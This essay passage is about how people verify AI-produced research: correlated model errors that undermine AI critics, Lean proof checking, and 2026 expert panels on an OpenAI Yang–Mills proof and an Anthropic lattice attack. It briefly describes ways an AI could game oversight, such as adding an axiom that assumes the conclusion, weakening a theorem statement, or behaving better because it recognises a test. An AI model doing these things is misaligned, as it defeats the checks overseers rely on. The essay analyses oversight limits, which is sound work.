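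A critic model from another company helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or basic design, but also if both are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models improved, and harder questions explained little of this trend. If it continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to detect those that remain.

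Evaluators can also have the same blind spot. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI model that grade work against a list of criteria, and found that errors were correlated across both kinds and across companies. In the DeepMind experiment, the solver, critic and evaluator were all Gemini models. A human evaluator at least has a different education, although people learn from AI systems and may pick up some of their mistakes.

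More discussion doesn't solve the problem. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), AI agents discussed questions without a separate evaluator. Their accuracy rose only slightly, and they were more often unanimous on a wrong answer. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. Each agent treats the others' answers as evidence, so agents can correct one another if they start with different views, but become surer of a misconception if they all start with it.

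*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tries to detect shared mistakes when no model objects. It pairs each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, a model might be asked whether a drug reduces admissions and, separately, whether it fails to reduce them. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one. The paper also trains a detector on the internal activity of pairs of models, to rank the claims both models accept by how likely they are to be shared errors. But the mistakes readable from that activity were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers, and harder to detect. The paired questions also miss a model that is consistently wrong, because it accepts the false statement, rejects the true one and passes the test.

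## Expert panels that judged AI-produced research in 2026

People who can't check an AI system's research, and who worry that a second AI system would make the same mistakes, can ask human experts to check it. In November 2026, one panel assessed a proof in mathematical physics and another assessed a new attack on encryption. Each reported within weeks, compared with about three years for the breast implant panel.

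### The committee on OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' account of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had used its quantum version for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined. Finding one is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. An OpenAI model found a proof for the pure theory, which includes the particles that carry the force but not the quarks they act on. The other half, known as the mass gap, remained open.

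OpenAI announced the result on 26 October. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described its models' manuscripts as "raw research data". The company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand the manuscripts. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the shepherds' tasks as understanding and verifying the proofs, explaining them, checking which earlier work they drew on and deciding how to release them.

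The Yang–Mills committee has five members: Michael Douglas, David Gross (chair), Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. This Gross is a physicist, not the Gross who studied expert witnesses. A court might regard the members as OpenAI's experts, because OpenAI approached them with a claim they had neither expected nor asked for. They reported on 25 November and did not say whether anyone had paid them. Unlike the experts Judge Pointer's selectors wanted for breast implants, they weren't new to the question. Jaffe had co-written the official description of the prize problem. That was probably an advantage, because the committee mainly had to decide whether the model had proved what physicists and mathematicians mean by the existence of Yang–Mills theory.

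### What a Lean check leaves for people to decide

The committee did not have to verify every step of the proof, because OpenAI had supplied it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

A person or an AI system writes the definitions, theorem and proof as Lean code. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, starting from a few axioms. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof, however persuasive the accompanying explanation. A gatekeeping judge, by contrast, can only estimate whether an expert's method is reliable. Lean comes closer to the verification in the laboratory disputes, though it doesn't correct the false steps it rejects.

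A tool called Comparator, listed on Lean's package index Reservoir, keeps the statement of a theorem, which people need to read, in a separate file from the proof, which they don't. It accepts the proof only if it establishes that exact statement and uses no axioms outside a short permitted list. Without the list, an AI system could add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. Users can also check the proof with a second, separately written kernel in case the first has a bug.

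People still have to read the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a faulty two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> if *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. This mistake does little harm, because Lean would reject any attempted proof.

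A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept a proof based on Fermat's own argument. A careless reader might then think that Lean had confirmed the whole theorem.

OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem had a weakness of this sort. On 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported that they were comparing the Lean definitions and statements with the standard ones, and the Lean proof with the human-readable version. By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had found that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

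Existence theorems are especially prone to this problem, because leaving out a requirement makes them easier to prove. For example, mathematicians already know of four-dimensional quantum theories that satisfy the usual axioms but whose particles never interact, so a theorem that required only those axioms would add nothing new.

Some statements are also very long. The AI company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Xena reports that the file stating the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, about 5,600 of which contain crucial definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. The blogger thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system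 proved it. That makes sense for a classification, because a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. A proof is less reassuring for an existence theorem, because a missing requirement makes the theorem easier to prove.

The phrase "checked in Lean" can also mislead people about which result Lean has checked. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers settles a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. About 250 papers, or 35% of the total, have code that at least states the main result. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code.

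A proof can be valid without showing why a result is true or who deserves credit for it. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses an OpenAI proof of a theorem that Yuen had left open in 2016. Yuen presumed the proof was correct because of the Lean version, but needed time to digest it and found the accompanying reasoning document "interesting but opaque". Most readers have little chance of following an explanation that is opaque to a specialist who has published on the problem. The Yang–Mills committee's other main criticism was that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Lean can't detect this because it checks only whether the steps are correct.

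### Holding back the proofs

The committee withheld OpenAI's material while checking it, which caused much controversy. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful because it lets experts release a proof together with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they concluded that a group applying such a policy should not also set it, and that physicists should first debate the policy openly, preferably through a professional society.

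Until then, they will not delay anything. On 25 November they released all their remaining material from OpenAI, marking it as unassessed and noting the problems they already knew of. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes a wider remit, including results on quantum chromodynamics, the full theory of the strong force, so the first report covered only part of the committee's work.

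The committee thus moved from gatekeeping to admission, much as a court might admit evidence and let the fact-finder decide how much weight to give it. Other physicists can now look for mistakes without waiting. Readers who can't follow the proofs have only the label to go by, but they can at least learn from it that nobody has finished checking.

### The panel on Anthropic's lattice attack

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) advises on how to disclose a break in encryption and warn the people affected. It names 21 members from universities and companies, who serve in a personal capacity, but does not say who chose them or whether anyone pays them.

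Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, made the group public in a post and then wrote that it was independent of the company. Otto (2026) reported this on 29 November in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, and noted that the group had not specified how it chose incidents or whether it had any formal authority. The next day, the group published an assessment of Anthropic's research. This was an awkward start for a neutral panel, but it isn't strong evidence of bias, because Anthropic published the papers and any cryptographer could read them and contradict the panel.

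Anthropic had shared the results with several members on 16 November, which gave them two weeks. The results concern lattice cryptography, which protects secrets with hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two American standards designed to resist quantum computers, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. Anthropic's model found a quantum attack that exploits this structure.

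The attack is important because the number of steps it takes grows slowly with *n*, the size of each structured block in the lattice. If an attack takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>512</sup>. For a fixed number of blocks, the new attack takes roughly *n*<sup>*c* log *n*</sup> steps, where *c* is a constant. If *c* were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, the same doubling would raise the number of steps only from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>81</sup>.

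The constant matters a great deal in practice. If it were 16, the attack would take 2<sup>1024</sup> steps when *n* is 256. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations and are still far beyond practical reach. The stronger versions of the standards add blocks but keep *n* at 256, so they don't grow in the way that most favours the new attack.

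Lean had confirmed Anthropic's proofs, but most people wanted to know whether their data was safe. To answer that, the panel had to work out what the theorem meant for the systems people use. It disclosed in a footnote that it had used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need. A mistake by those models probably wouldn't matter much here, because the attack would be impractical even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a billion (about 2<sup>30</sup>).

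The panel expected someone to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would threaten the standards. It still advised organisations to keep moving to the standards, since a quantum computer could break older encryption with far fewer resources. It also recommended choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and standardising more alternatives.

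CIRG found no fault with the papers, but it asked AI companies to share more of their work, including what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each. Anthropic had reported finding no better attack on unstructured lattices, and the panel treated this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. That evidence would be much weaker after a week of failed attempts than after a year, and only Anthropic knows how much effort went into the search.

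On 3 December NIST (2026), the American agency that sets the standards, announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in the standards. NIST has an interest in defending them, so its statement is more convincing alongside the panel's. However, even a clear expert assessment can lose detail when it is reported to the public. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, told readers that the research weakened the mathematics behind two standards "only slightly". The panel concluded that the attack changes the long-run theory considerably but currently does nothing to make the standards easier to break.

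Two days after NIST's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found other weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice papers, in cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the US government and consulted it about what to publish. Until someone shares the details, independent cryptographers can't assess those weaknesses as CIRG assessed the lattice attack.

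### Research that no proof checker can settle

Lean can't check forecasts, such as whether the lattice attack will improve enough to matter. Most alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, depends on experiments and on how people interpret them.

Suppose an AI system reports that a new training method halves how often a model deceives its users. Lean could confirm that the statistical formula is valid, and ordinary software could repeat the calculation. Neither check would show whether the test questions captured what people mean by deception, or whether the model behaved better only because it recognised the test. Someone could prove that any model meeting a certain condition will never deceive users, but researchers would still need experiments to find out whether a real model meets that condition.

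A program can recompute Kenton and colleagues' accuracy figures for training with a critic, but only further experiments can show whether the benefit would hold with a different model.

AI companies still use people for this kind of work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Their protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication, much like the rules courts write for experts. These rules matter more here than they did for the Yang–Mills committee. Lean will reject an invalid step even if a biased mathematician approves the proof, but there is no comparable check on an assessor's opinion that a model is safe.

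### Panels that work more slowly than the systems they assess

About 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. A formal check in Lean helped people keep up with the agents, and Quanta Magazine reported that it gave mathematicians confidence in the proof.

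The Yang–Mills committee reported on its first submission about a month after OpenAI's announcement, even though a computer had already settled whether the proof was valid. If each of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers took a month, a single committee would need about 60 years. Most of the papers are surely easier to assess than one on a Millennium Prize problem, and many committees could work at once. But one company released all 722 together, and its models will produce more while people are still reading these.

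More money would help up to a point. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation have committed $15 million in funding and resources for mathematicians who evaluate AI research. That would be about $21,000 for each of the 719 papers left after the three withdrawals. It could pay for a lot of careful reading, but few people are qualified to do it. Two of the three funders also make the systems whose work the mathematicians will assess.

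Academic conferences have the same problem on a larger scale. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 in each of the last two years and expects 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, perhaps many more without new limits. Even if only one of the 99 programme committee members read each paper, 1,600 submissions would mean about 16 papers per member, up from about eight.

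STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* limits each author to five papers, submitted under their own name, and requires them to provide a video. The organisers worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about papers they generated with AI. Courts have the same difficulty with a technician who only ran the machine. The organisers will also make every submission public, partly so that reviewers can use AI models without breaching confidentiality.

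AI help could speed up review considerably, as it did when CIRG estimated the resources the lattice attack would need. But if reviewing a paper takes 30 days and AI can do 20 days of that work, the remaining ten days of human work limit the panel to three times its old pace, however fast the AI becomes. To go faster, the reviewers would have to let AI do the interpretation too, and accept its opinion on the questions people wanted a human panel to answer.
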